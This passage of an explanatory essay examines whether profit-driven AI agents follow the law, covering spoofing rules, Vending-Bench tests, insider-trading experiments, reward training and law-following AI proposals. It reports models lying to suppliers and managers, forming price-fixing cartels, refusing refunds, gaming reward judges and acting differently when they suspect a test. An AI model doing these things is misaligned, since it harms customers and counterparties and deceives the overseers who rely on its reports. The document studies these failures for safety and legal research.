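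A firm can instead replace the intent rule with a precise one that the machinery can enforce. It might forbid its agent to cancel a large order within one second of placing it, a rule that is easy to write in temporal logic. Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed open that long, so the rule would have disrupted his scheme. It could also have affected up to 35% of other high-frequency traders' large orders, although some of those were filled rather than cancelled.

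An agent trained for profit under this rule would obey it perfectly and could still learn to spoof by cancelling after 1.1 seconds. Whether this was profitable would depend on how often other traders filled the false bids during the extra second. A firm could measure that in a simulator before adopting the rule.

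## Do language models that know the law obey it when only profit counts?

An agent like Byrd's starts with an empty table and no information about markets or law, so a firm that wants it to leave large orders open for a second has to write that rule itself. A language model, by contrast, has learned to predict the next word in a large collection of text, including statutes and court cases, before anyone gives it a goal. It may therefore already contain a limit that the reward omits.

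### What the model knows beforehand

Kolt notes that language models already do statutory research and interpret contracts. Unlike the formal methods, a model with these skills can recognise an email as an offer to fix prices without a list of forbidden states, and it can at least discuss the purpose of a bid.

Knowing the law is different from obeying it. The text from which a model learns the law also describes successful frauds and how people concealed them, and a model that predicts text well has learned from both. Developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), this training mostly targets users' instructions and AI companies' policies rather than the law. The policies and the law both condemn fraud, but a company's policy may not mention a legal rule that matters a great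 deal in some line of business.

A language model can be told to maximise profit in its prompt, the text it reads before acting, or it can be trained with profit as the reward. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and may weaken any restraint they contained, whereas a prompt leaves them unchanged. Most published tests use a prompt, so they show how much restraint remains when a model is instructed to maximise profit. A model that passes them could still fail after a few weeks of training on profit.

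### An insider tip

An early test of the first kind used GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had it manage a simulated share portfolio. A manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed better results. The model looked for safe trades and found none. Then a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

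GPT-4 traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of the runs. When it reported the trade to its manager, it hid the real reason about 90% of the time. In its private reasoning, it often identified the tip as inside information and weighed the risk of acting on it, so ignorance of the law doesn't explain the result.

A human trader who did this would be committing an offence in the United States. Nobody ordered the model to break the law or trained it on trading profits, and the pressure came entirely from the messages. The companies were invented, and it is unknown whether GPT-4 took them for real. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the rates are now of historical interest, but much newer models have also combined legal knowledge with unlawful conduct.

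### A year with a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers customers. Andon Labs scores the model only on its bank balance at the end, and the prompt tells it to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. According to the research group Epoch AI, the difficulties include suppliers that try to exploit the model, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

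In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another and "management". Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, reports that in a July 2026 round management replied to every message that it might or might not act, and never intervened. A model that broke the law in this market therefore faced no sanction.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 with earlier models.

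| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Price-fixing in the arena | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined a cartel in all six games | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | None; considered and rejected it about 30 times | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | None | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | None | Yes |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model had in front of it, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This matters because models often misremember prices. Some of the lies that met this standard were elaborate. Opus 5.5 took the prices it had been paying, multiplied each by about 0.79, and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts for months. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a rival supplier that it was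 paying $1.00, a price it had requested and been refused. The rival supplier matched the $1.00 price.

A false quote of this kind may be fraud if the supplier relies on it, although the law tolerates some bluffing over prices. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw, and Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Whether each act was unlawful would depend on the contract and the country.

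The most profitable model in the comparison, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515 and never lied, so a high score does not require deception. Honesty may still reduce profit, because Astra may be better at business than the other models and might have earned more by lying. Opus 5.5 gave up cartels and earned less than Opus 5 in the table. Giving up cartels can't explain that difference, because each model in the table ran alone and had no rivals to collude with.

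### Knowing that it is price-fixing

The arena cartels are the clearest breach of law in these tests. American antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890, makes it a crime for competitors to agree on prices, even if the agreement fails. The arena emails contain such an agreement, whereas Tran and Yu's forced price cuts could not prove that one existed.

Сизов describes how one price-fixing agreement came about. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, suggested that none of the machines should sell water, which cost the models $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately set its own price at $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it, saying that Sol's conduct was competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus 5 also cut its price to $2.14, Sol complained to management and asked for a penalty. An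 antitrust lawyer would say that both broke the law by agreeing on $2.15, and that undercutting that price afterwards was lawful.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 wrote that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later proposed price floors and a division of products between the vending machines. Dividing a market between competitors is also generally illegal. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi K3, a Chinese model in the same games.

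*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports a June 2026 test in which Claude Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, the model considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". In five arena games, it was the only one of three models to start any price collusion. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, and GPT-5.5 always turned them down.

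In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two models equally prone to forming cartels would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent around six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. After allowing for this, Andon Labs found its rate of coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

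Fable 5 did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model avoids conduct that is easy to detect but engages in conduct that is harder to flag. The pattern could also come from the training text, where insurance fraud nearly always appears as a crime, while an email about "stabilising" prices resembles ordinary business correspondence. A test that varied the chance of detection but kept the offence the same could distinguish between these explanations.

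Refunds are less clear evidence, because some of the simulated customers' demands are unjustified and refusing them isn't always wrong. Refusing to refund a faulty product may breach consumer law, and promising a refund with no intention of paying it comes closer to fraud. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that three earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, lied about paying refunds, and that Opus 4.8 did not. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six arena games, according to TechRepublic. Opus 5.5 still refuses refunds, and Grok 4.7 refuses most of them.

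Behaviour has improved between some models and worsened between others. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors. Fable 5 and Opus 5 formed cartels again, but Opus 5.5 did not. GPT-6 Sol is the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. The pretraining data for all of these models presumably covered the Sherman Act, so the differences most likely come from later training.

### Does the model think it is real?

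No customer lost any money in these simulations, and the models' reasoning often seems to take this into account. Fable 5's reasoning included the argument that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". One could argue that Fable 5 didn't break the law, just as a person who forms a cartel in a board game doesn't.

Its successor, Fable 5.2, went further when tested in November 2026. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports Andon Labs' finding that the model recalled the research paper behind the benchmark, including how the simulator calculates demand. It interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It ranked twelfth, partly because it placed only small orders and bargained weakly.

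Such suspicion can bias the results in either direction. Fable 5 used the simulation as an excuse for misconduct, so it may be less likely to form cartels in a real business. But suspicion can also make a model behave better in a test than it would elsewhere. peralice (2026) measured this second effect in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

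The shortcut broke the rules of a task, not a law, and peralice calls the work very tentative, as it was done in a couple of days. Still, it shows how far a test can mislead, since anyone who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the model's cheating in the unlabelled version by a factor of nearly five.

Anthropic's audits suggest that the problem is growing. The company reported that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

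One way around the difficulty is to use real money. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with bank accounts and paying customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business lost money. Astra lost the least because it spent little, though it sold nothing. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service. The 15 businesses made only 12 sales, so the models had few customers to cheat. A longer run would be more informative, provided that the models believe the businesses are real. A model that mistakes a real business for a test might treat real customers as imaginary, which is a worse failure than misbehaving in a simulator.

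### A target on one side and a rule on the other

Vending-Bench leaves the model to come across the law by itself. Other tests put a rule in direct conflict with a performance target and measure how often the model chooses the target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) has 40 workplace scenarios in which an agent must reach a figure, such as a delivery rate, that conflicts with ethical, legal or safety constraints.

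Each scenario came in two versions. In one, the instructions required the result. In the other, they only made the agent's success depend on the figure and left the agent to decide how to reach it. The second version is closer to the position of a profit-maximising agent, because nobody orders the misconduct.

Across 12 models, the share of runs with a serious violation ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine models between 30% and 50%. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most capable models tested, had the highest rate, so its greater ability did not make it more obedient. When the researchers later asked the models to judge their own actions, the models often called them unethical.

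The rates include breaches of safety rules and professional ethics as well as breaches of law, so they are not crime rates. Language models graded the agents' behaviour, and the scenarios were simulated, so some agents may have suspected a test. The models are now a year old, but the range of scores may hold for longer than the individual scores. One model almost never put the target first and another usually did, although any of them could presumably have explained the rules.

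### What people ask for when they set a goal

The person who writes the goal also matters. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who hand a task to a machine. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and reported the result. They earned more money for reporting higher numbers, and nothing stopped them from lying.

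Some people reported the die rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a program, either by giving it explicit rules (such as "if the die shows 3, report 3") or by setting a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | about 95% |
| By giving the program explicit rules | about 75% |
| By setting a goal | 12–16% |

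Someone who writes "if the die shows 3, report 6" is plainly telling the agent to lie. Moving a dial towards profit has the same result without anyone having to spell out the lie. A trading firm tells its agent to "maximise profit", and these experiments suggest that some of the people who give that instruction realise the agent may cheat.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for language models and for human helpers. When the instructions plainly called for cheating, the models complied much more often than the humans did. The most effective safeguard explicitly forbade cheating in that task and was placed next to the request, while general reminders about ethics were less effective.

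Misreporting a die roll breaks a norm of honesty and the rules of the experiment, but it is hardly a crime. A further experiment used a tax-reporting game, which is closer to law. Test awareness matters less for the main finding than it does in Vending-Bench, because the dishonesty came from people choosing a setting for real payment. But those people knew they were in a study, and a die roll has no victim who might complain, so the rates of dishonesty are unlikely to be the same at a bank. The difference between a rule and a goal is a more useful result than the rates.

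### When profit becomes the training signal

All the results so far come from models whose parameters stayed fixed while they pursued the goal. Andon Labs suspects that models misbehave in its tests because their earlier training rewarded such behaviour, but testing a finished model can't confirm that. Training a model on profit checks this more directly.

A simple calculation shows what to expect. Many training methods subtract a charge from the reward when the model drifts away from its starting behaviour. Write π₀ for the starting model's chance of taking an action, r for the action's reward and β (beta) for the size of the charge. The best policy under that charge takes each action with a chance proportional to

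π₀ × e^(r/β)

Suppose a model chooses between an honest plan and a cartel, and at the start proposes the cartel in one run out of 100. The effect of training depends on how much more the cartel earns, measured in units of β:

| Extra reward from the cartel | Chance of a cartel after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2β | 7% |
| 5β | 60% |
| 10β | 99.6% |

The model's initial reluctance therefore affects what it learns, but a large enough profit still overwhelms it. Byrd's agent, which started with an empty table, had no such reluctance. If the model's starting chance of choosing the cartel were exactly zero, no reward could raise it, but a language model seldom rules out any action completely. A very small chance can still protect the model in practice, because it may never try the cartel during training and so never learn that it is profitable.

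El and Zou (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches from descriptions of real products. Another language model played customers choosing between competing pitches, and the researchers trained the two models on the pitches that won. This method is a simpler relative of RL because the model learns by imitating its own successes.

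Training raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. The second figure is a relative increase, not the share of pitches that were deceptive. Deception increased even though the prompt told the models to stick to the facts. One trained model advertised a product as soft silicone when the description had not mentioned silicone.

A false claim about what a product is made of can break consumer protection law. El and Zou measured whether a pitch misrepresented the product description, which is a broader test, so their figure includes some claims that a court would ignore. The models may have treated the exercise as artificial, but they had as much reason to do so before training as after it, so the change is more informative than the level before or after training alone. The customers are the weak point, because real buyers can return a product and complain, and a reward that included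 returns would make some of those false claims unprofitable.

Tran and Yu also trained a pricing model directly on a commercial reward, and it learned to match a rival's price cuts because matching was profitable. Both studies used models far smaller than those in Vending-Bench. For large models, the closest evidence is about how extended RL training affects a model's priorities in general.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single RL run. The researchers taught each version that its grader, the system that assigns the reward, wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted.

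The experiment involved no law, and a model that sides with a grader over a user is at most going against what the developer wanted. The experiment studies the model's beliefs about its grader, so test awareness can't be treated as a nuisance. The run also left out safety training, so the result doesn't show how often any model on sale would side with a grader over a user.

The good results in the other tests may show only that models follow the law when they expect to be graded on it. Suppose a firm trains a model on profit and has a compliance team grade some of its work. A model that has learned to serve its grader would follow the law where it expects the team to look and pursue profit elsewhere. Its legal knowledge would help it tell the two situations apart. Training it on more statutes would not make it treat the law as binding when nobody is grading, and whether some other training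 could is a separate question.

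## Can a model be trained to follow the law rather than weigh the penalty?

An agent that learns from penalties will break the law whenever the profit is larger than the penalty. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) instead propose AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to do anything illegal for them, however much the users would gain. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

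An agent that weighs the penalty compares its gain with p × F, the chance of a sanction times its size. A law-following agent can't always be sure what the law is, so one way to write its rule is:

choose the most profitable action for which q ≤ τ

Here q is the chance that a court with all the facts would find the action unlawful, and τ (tau) is the highest chance the designer will accept. Suppose a day of spoofing earns an extra $61,359 and carries a 1% chance of a $2 million fine. The expected fine is $20,000, so an agent that weighs the penalty will spoof. If q is 95% and τ is 5%, the law-following agent won't spoof, even if nobody could catch it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, discuss basing such judgements on predictions of what courts would do.

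A constraint or a shield can also rule out actions, but somebody has to define the forbidden actions first. The 2025 article argues that language models make this step unnecessary because they can read laws as legislatures wrote them. It predicts that future agents will find the relevant law, apply it, keep up with amendments and consult human lawyers in hard cases.

The proposal is aimed mainly at governments, because immunity often protects officials from lawsuits and the threat of prison doesn't deter a program. Trading firms are easier to sue. Some workshop participants expected ordinary liability to keep private firms careful. Others pointed out that firms insure themselves against liability, and that insurance does not seem to have improved cybersecurity much.

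### Rules, methods and concepts

Kolt and colleagues treat law-following as one part of legal alignment, the design of AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. They describe three ways to do this. An agent can take its rules from the law, so that it does only what a human in its place could lawfully do. It can use lawyers' methods of interpretation, such as comparing a doubtful case with precedents or asking what a rule is for. Designers can also use legal relationships as a model for how the agent should deal with its owner. In agency law, for example, an employee with unclear instructions must sometimes ask for clarification.

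A trading agent, for example, needs the ban on spoofing, a way to interpret "intent to cancel", and a duty to ask the firm about doubtful orders.

They argue for using law, rather than a policy that an AI company writes for itself, mainly because law is more legitimate. In a democracy, the public has some say in legislation and can see how it is made. They also regard legal compliance as a minimum, to which developers can add other safeguards.

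In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) suggested something similar for trading. Hall was an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee and was giving a personal view. Hall imagined "Flo", a neural network that profits by predicting other traders' behaviour. Flo might learn that it earns most in unstable markets, and so make a shock worse.

Hall proposed training Flo on a "constitution", a set of written principles that includes the regulator's or exchange's rule book. Regulators could require this, though Hall was unsure they needed to, since human managers are already responsible for what their algorithms do. Each firm would have to adapt the rules to its own model and update the training whenever the model's behaviour departed from what the regulator intended.

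### Criticise, then revise

Hall took the idea of a constitution from Anthropic, which introduced constitutional AI in 2022. In outline, it works like this:

1. The model answers a prompt.
2. It reads one of the written principles and criticises its answer in that light.
3. It rewrites the answer. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat with other principles.
4. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers, so that it learns to give such answers straight away.
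5. A model compares pairs of new answers against the principles, and RL rewards the kind it prefers.

Up to step 4 there is no reward. The model learns by imitating its own corrected work, so it has no penalty to weigh against a profit.

In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) replaced the principles with articles of the French Penal Code. They used only steps 1 to 3, while the model was answering, and did not train it. Their system sorts a request into one of five themes, such as fraud or discrimination, and supplies the articles the researchers chose for that theme. The model then checks whether its first answer could lead to a violation, and revises it.

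They tried this on 1,000 prompts designed to get harmful answers, and compared it with four rounds of criticism and revision under Anthropic's principles. GPT-5 judged how many answers were harmful:

| Model | First answer | After Anthropic's principles | After the Penal Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |

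The legal version also took less than half the time, because it needed only one round. But the statutes may not be the only reason for its results, since its instructions also told the model to remove anything that could encourage harm, even indirectly or in fiction, which is a common disguise for harmful requests. Running the same instructions without the statutes would show how much the law contributed. The researchers also excluded prompts outside the five themes.

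The test was about helping other people commit crimes, which is easier for an agent to refuse than committing a profitable offence itself. The model also had to ask whether its answer could lead to a violation "even minimally", a standard so strict that a trader applying it to its own orders might never place a bid.

### Reasoning from the law before answering

A model can also be trained to reason through the rules before it answers, as in deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published in 2024. The model first answers prompts that include the relevant policy and writes out how the policy applies. A judge model filters out the poor examples. Developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy. Finally, they use RL to reward answers that the judge rates as consistent with the policy.

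In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) in Hong Kong used a similar sequence with real laws. They started with 6,348 cases under the EU's data protection law (GDPR), the American health privacy law (HIPAA) and the EU AI Act. They describe these as real cases, although the 3,000 about the AI Act can hardly be court rulings, because the Act's first provisions only began to apply in February 2025. In each case, the model had to decide whether the law permitted the conduct, prohibited it or did not apply.

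A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers kept the examples that passed their checks. A small model learned to imitate these, then went through RL with a reward of 1 for the correct verdict and 0 otherwise. These are the percentages of correct verdicts on the fifth of the cases held out for testing:

| Stage | GDPR | HIPAA | AI Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
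| Original model (Qwen2.5-7B) | 88.05 | 76.74 | 47.16 | 70.65 |
| After training on science and maths reasoning | 87.26 | 81.39 | 70.50 | 79.71 |
| After imitating legal reasoning | 91.71 | 86.04 | 84.33 | 87.36 |
| After RL | 92.19 | 88.37 | 84.33 | 88.29 |

Most of the improvement came before the RL stage, although the paper's title credits RL. RL added one correct verdict on the HIPAA test, which had only about 43 cases, about three on GDPR, and none on the AI Act. RL helped much more when the researchers skipped the imitation stage, raising one model's AI Act score by 20 points.

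In a harder follow-up test, *Safety Compliance* (2025), Hu, Jing and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 to generate 2,696 cases, one permitted and one prohibited for each branch of the AI Act and GDPR. They trained a newer small model on half the cases and tested it on the rest, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on the AI Act rose from 56.41% to 63.66% after imitation and 66.86% after RL, so the trained model still misjudged about a third of those cases. On GDPR, accuracy rose from 65.42% to 75.69% and then 77.27%.

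An 8-billion-parameter version of the earlier Context Reasoner scored 57.24% on the new AI Act cases and 62.85% on GDPR, about the same as a model with no legal training. Skill on one collection of cases evidently didn't carry over to another about the same laws. The correct answers are also in some doubt, because DeepSeek-V3.1, which wrote the cases, scored only 59% and 64% when tested on them. Three doctoral students rated a sample of the cases highly, but no court has ruled on any of them.

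More fundamentally, both experiments reward a model for judging somebody else's conduct, and a trader could pass an exam on market abuse and still spoof. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) comes closer to testing a model's own conduct. It describes an RL method that uses about 700 invented examples to teach a model what information to share while it carries out a task. The training substantially reduced improper disclosure without making the model worse at its tasks, and the improvement carried over to a separate test of assistants' actions. But the rules were privacy norms, not statutes, and the model had no incentive to break them comparable to a trader's profit.

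### When another model is the judge

A reward for the correct verdict works only when someone already knows the verdict. Nobody knows the verdict on a new trading strategy, so a judge model would have to read the statute and the agent's conduct and give a score, which reinforcement learning would use as the reward.

Judge models have so far mostly graded legal reasoning. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), Gemma-3-27B graded the reasoning of a 4-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning. The small model's score rose from 4.02 to 4.77, close to the larger model's 4.82. Grading the reasoning also produced more correct outcomes than rewarding the outcome alone, though training took 41.6 hours instead of 18.6. The gains held up when a different model did the final grading, so the small model had not simply learned to satisfy the judge used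 in training.

A judge model can still be wrong. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) compared three judge models with three legal experts on 200 cases. Qwen3-32B came closest to the experts' level of agreement with one another. GPT-4o did worse, possibly because it was trained on less Chinese legal text. A judge model that works well in one country may therefore be a poor choice in another.

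A model in training can also exploit whatever the judge overlooks. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a model that earned extra reward for citing genuine statutes and learned to collect it by repeating its citations. When the researchers changed the schedule of that reward during training, the model repeated citations less and its score on the legal task rose to 0.681.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a model only for citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because it stopped giving an answer in 89% of cases. Its essays usually reached the limit of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) before they got to the answer. Nobody would choose this reward for a real system, and a higher limit might have let the model answer more of the questions. But all the case names that the researchers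 extracted from one set of its essays passed an automatic check of their format, so a judge would have to look each one up in a database to find out whether the case was real.

Even a small error rate in the judge can make breaking the law worthwhile for a trading agent, because unlawful trading can be so profitable. Suppose the firm rewards the agent for a day's profit only if the judge finds that day's trading lawful. Given the profits of Byrd's unconstrained and restricted agents, spoofing would still earn more reward on average if the judge missed it on more than about one day in 150. The firm would then have trained the agent to look for unlawful trades that the judge misses, even if it wanted the agent to treat the law as binding.

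### An order the model will probably cancel

Suppose a firm asks a model trained to follow the law to buy 1,000 shares. The best offer is $100.01, and the model considers bidding $99.97. Its records show that it cancelled 95% of such bids unfilled because the price moved away, so it will probably cancel this one too.

The American ban covers bids that a trader places with the intent to cancel, which is different from expecting to cancel. Somebody who applies for a very competitive job expects a rejection but doesn't intend one. The model should then look at how courts and regulators have drawn this distinction. The CFTC accepts good-faith cancellations, and in Coscia's case the appeal court said that lawful traders cancel because of something that happens after they place the order. Finally, the model can check whether it would still place the bid if somebody were certain to fill it. It would,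 since it is trying to buy 1,000 shares and would save $40. The bid is lawful, and the model should place it.

Two small changes to the facts lead to different answers:

| Order | Purpose | American rule on intent | EU rule on false signals | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid for 1,000 | Buy 1,000 | Lawful | Probably lawful, because the demand is real | Place it |
| Bid for 3,000 | Buy 1,000, expecting a partial fill | Doubtful | Riskier, because the bid overstates demand | Bid for 1,000, or ask the firm |
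| Bid for 3,000 | Raise the price before selling | Spoofing | Manipulation | Refuse |

All three orders may have the same 95% chance of cancellation, so a rule against orders that the model will probably cancel would get the top row wrong. The lawyers' methods matter for the middle row. A strict reading of the American text might allow the larger bid if the model would accept a complete fill, while the answer under a reading based on the rule's purpose would depend on whether the extra 2,000 shares mislead anyone. The 2026 workshop report leaves open which approach a law-following agent should take. The model doesn't have to choose here, because it can get what the firm wants with a smaller bid.

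If the model forecasts a 99.9% chance that it will cancel an order, a prosecutor could argue that it never really meant to trade. Coscia's large orders went unfilled about that often. The model's forecast may also be on record, whereas a human trader can be vague about the odds. But the forecast alone shouldn't be enough to prove intent, because a trader may sincerely bid far below the market in case of a crash, even though the bid will probably be cancelled.

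Training a model to make these distinctions is harder than describing them. If the judge relies on the model's stated purpose, the model can learn to write "buy 1,000 shares" before every order. The judge would do better to check the firm's instructions and the model's holdings, then rerun the decision with the order guaranteed to fill.

### Whose law, and from which year?

The table has separate columns for American and EU law, but a real order may fall under both. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might apply: where the system operates, where its servers are, where the developer or user is based, and where the affected people live. The trading model could follow the stricter rule in each row, but it would then forgo some lawful trades.

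That approach fails when one country requires what another forbids. For example, a court may order a firm to hand over records that a foreign privacy law protects. Lawyers have principles for deciding which law applies, and Kolt and colleagues suggest including those principles in the system's instructions. Nobody has yet shown that a model applies them reliably. *Context Reasoner* does not address even the conflicts between the GDPR and the AI Act, which come from the same legislature.

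Laws also change after training. A model trained on the American statutes of 2009 would not have learned the spoofing ban, which came a year later. Kolt and colleagues see an advantage in legislatures keeping the law up to date, because developers don't have to rewrite the target themselves, but those updates don't reach a model that has already been trained.

Delage and colleagues' method handles changes in the law better, because the articles are in the prompt and a firm can replace them the day an amendment takes effect. This is a good reason to train a model to look up and apply the law rather than memorise it. The training should include invented or amended laws, so that the model learns to follow the text it is given even when it remembers an older version.

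### Laws that are unjust, or that nobody expected to enforce

The argument from legitimacy is weakest where the legislature isn't legitimate. A government might require AI systems to report its critics, and a model that obeyed every law would report them.

O'Keefe answers that a law-following agent need not follow all laws. In the comments on *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, an early online version of the proposal, he points out that he defined law-following as compliance with "some defined set" of human rules. The critic replied that if a law is obviously a good idea in all circumstances, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. That depends on whose preferences the AI follows, since a trader who wants to spoof would prefer an agent that helps.

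The 2025 article proposes starting with core parts of constitutional and criminal law, which should exclude some of the worst commands. Because legal compliance is only a minimum, a developer can also train an agent to refuse orders that are lawful but cruel. Neither approach fully solves the problem, since somebody still has to decide which laws the agent may ignore. If the AI company decides, it regains much of the power that legal alignment was supposed to take from it.

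Even good laws can cause trouble when machines obey them perfectly. O'Keefe and colleagues report from the workshop that people often resent perfect enforcement of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Legislators may also have written some rules expecting officials to enforce them only occasionally. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that, for many laws, agents probably shouldn't obey "perfectly". This is a weak objection to obeying the ban on spoofing perfectly, since hardly anyone thinks moderate spoofing is good for a market. It is a stronger objection for trading's paperwork rules, where an agent that stops at every minor defect could do more harm than the defects do.

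### Does the model treat the law as a duty?

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt calls AI agents "de facto" subjects of law because what they do either complies with the law or violates it, whatever their legal status. On this view, only conduct matters. That is enough for the other traders in a market, who aren't harmed when a model refuses to spoof, even if its reason for refusing is bad.

A model's reason for complying matters for predicting what it will do next. Hall wanted tests to show that a trading model values compliance itself, "rather than just not getting caught". Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that alignment research undermines the assumption that legal compliance will last. None of the experiments above can resolve this objection, because they reward correct verdicts or good reasoning, and a model that privately weighs penalties can produce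 both.

A better test would change the enforcement and the law separately. Tell the model in one scenario that the regulator has stopped enforcing a rule, and in another that the legislature has repealed it:

| What the model has learned | Enforcement stops, rule remains | Legislature repeals the rule |
|---|---|---|
| To weigh the penalty | Breaks the rule | Stops following it |
| A fixed habit | Keeps following it | Keeps following it |
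| To treat the law as binding | Keeps following it | Stops following it |

The rule should be morally neutral, such as a deadline for filing a report. A ban on spoofing would be a poor choice, because a model might refuse to mislead other traders even after a repeal. The scenarios should also make breaking the rule profitable, because otherwise the model in the top row would have no reason to behave differently.

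A model that detects the test could give the answers in the bottom row without acting on them elsewhere, and several recent models often suspect that they are being tested. A pass would also apply only to the model as it was when tested. Hall warns that neural networks can overwrite what they learned earlier, and that managers must keep reinforcing the rules. A firm that continues to train its model on profit would have to repeat the test after each round of training.

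## What is left for rules, testing and supervision?

A firm that keeps training its model to maximise profit must keep testing it, and the law already requires some testing. The rules on computer trading apply to any program that sends orders, whether a person wrote its strategy or the program learned it.

### What trading firms must already do

In the European Union, these duties come from MiFID II, the main law on investment firms, and from a technical standard called RTS 6. A firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live market before launching or substantially changing it. The tests must ensure that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner" and does not contribute to disorderly trading. A person chosen by senior management must approve the launch.

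Once the algorithm is trading, the firm's systems must block any order that is too large or priced too far from the market, and must limit how many messages the algorithm sends. The firm needs a kill switch that cancels all its unfilled orders at once. It must also automatically monitor its orders for signs of manipulation, with alerts ready by the next trading day.

In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, which applies to the broker whose connection carries an order to the exchange. The broker must block orders that exceed a credit limit or look like mistakes, and must have procedures for reviewing trades afterwards. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 when faulty software flooded the market with orders. The rule covers shares and other securities but not futures,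 which are what the statute defining spoofing covers. Futures brokers have a more general duty to supervise their business diligently, and the CFTC relied on that duty in its case against JPMorgan's brokerage arm.

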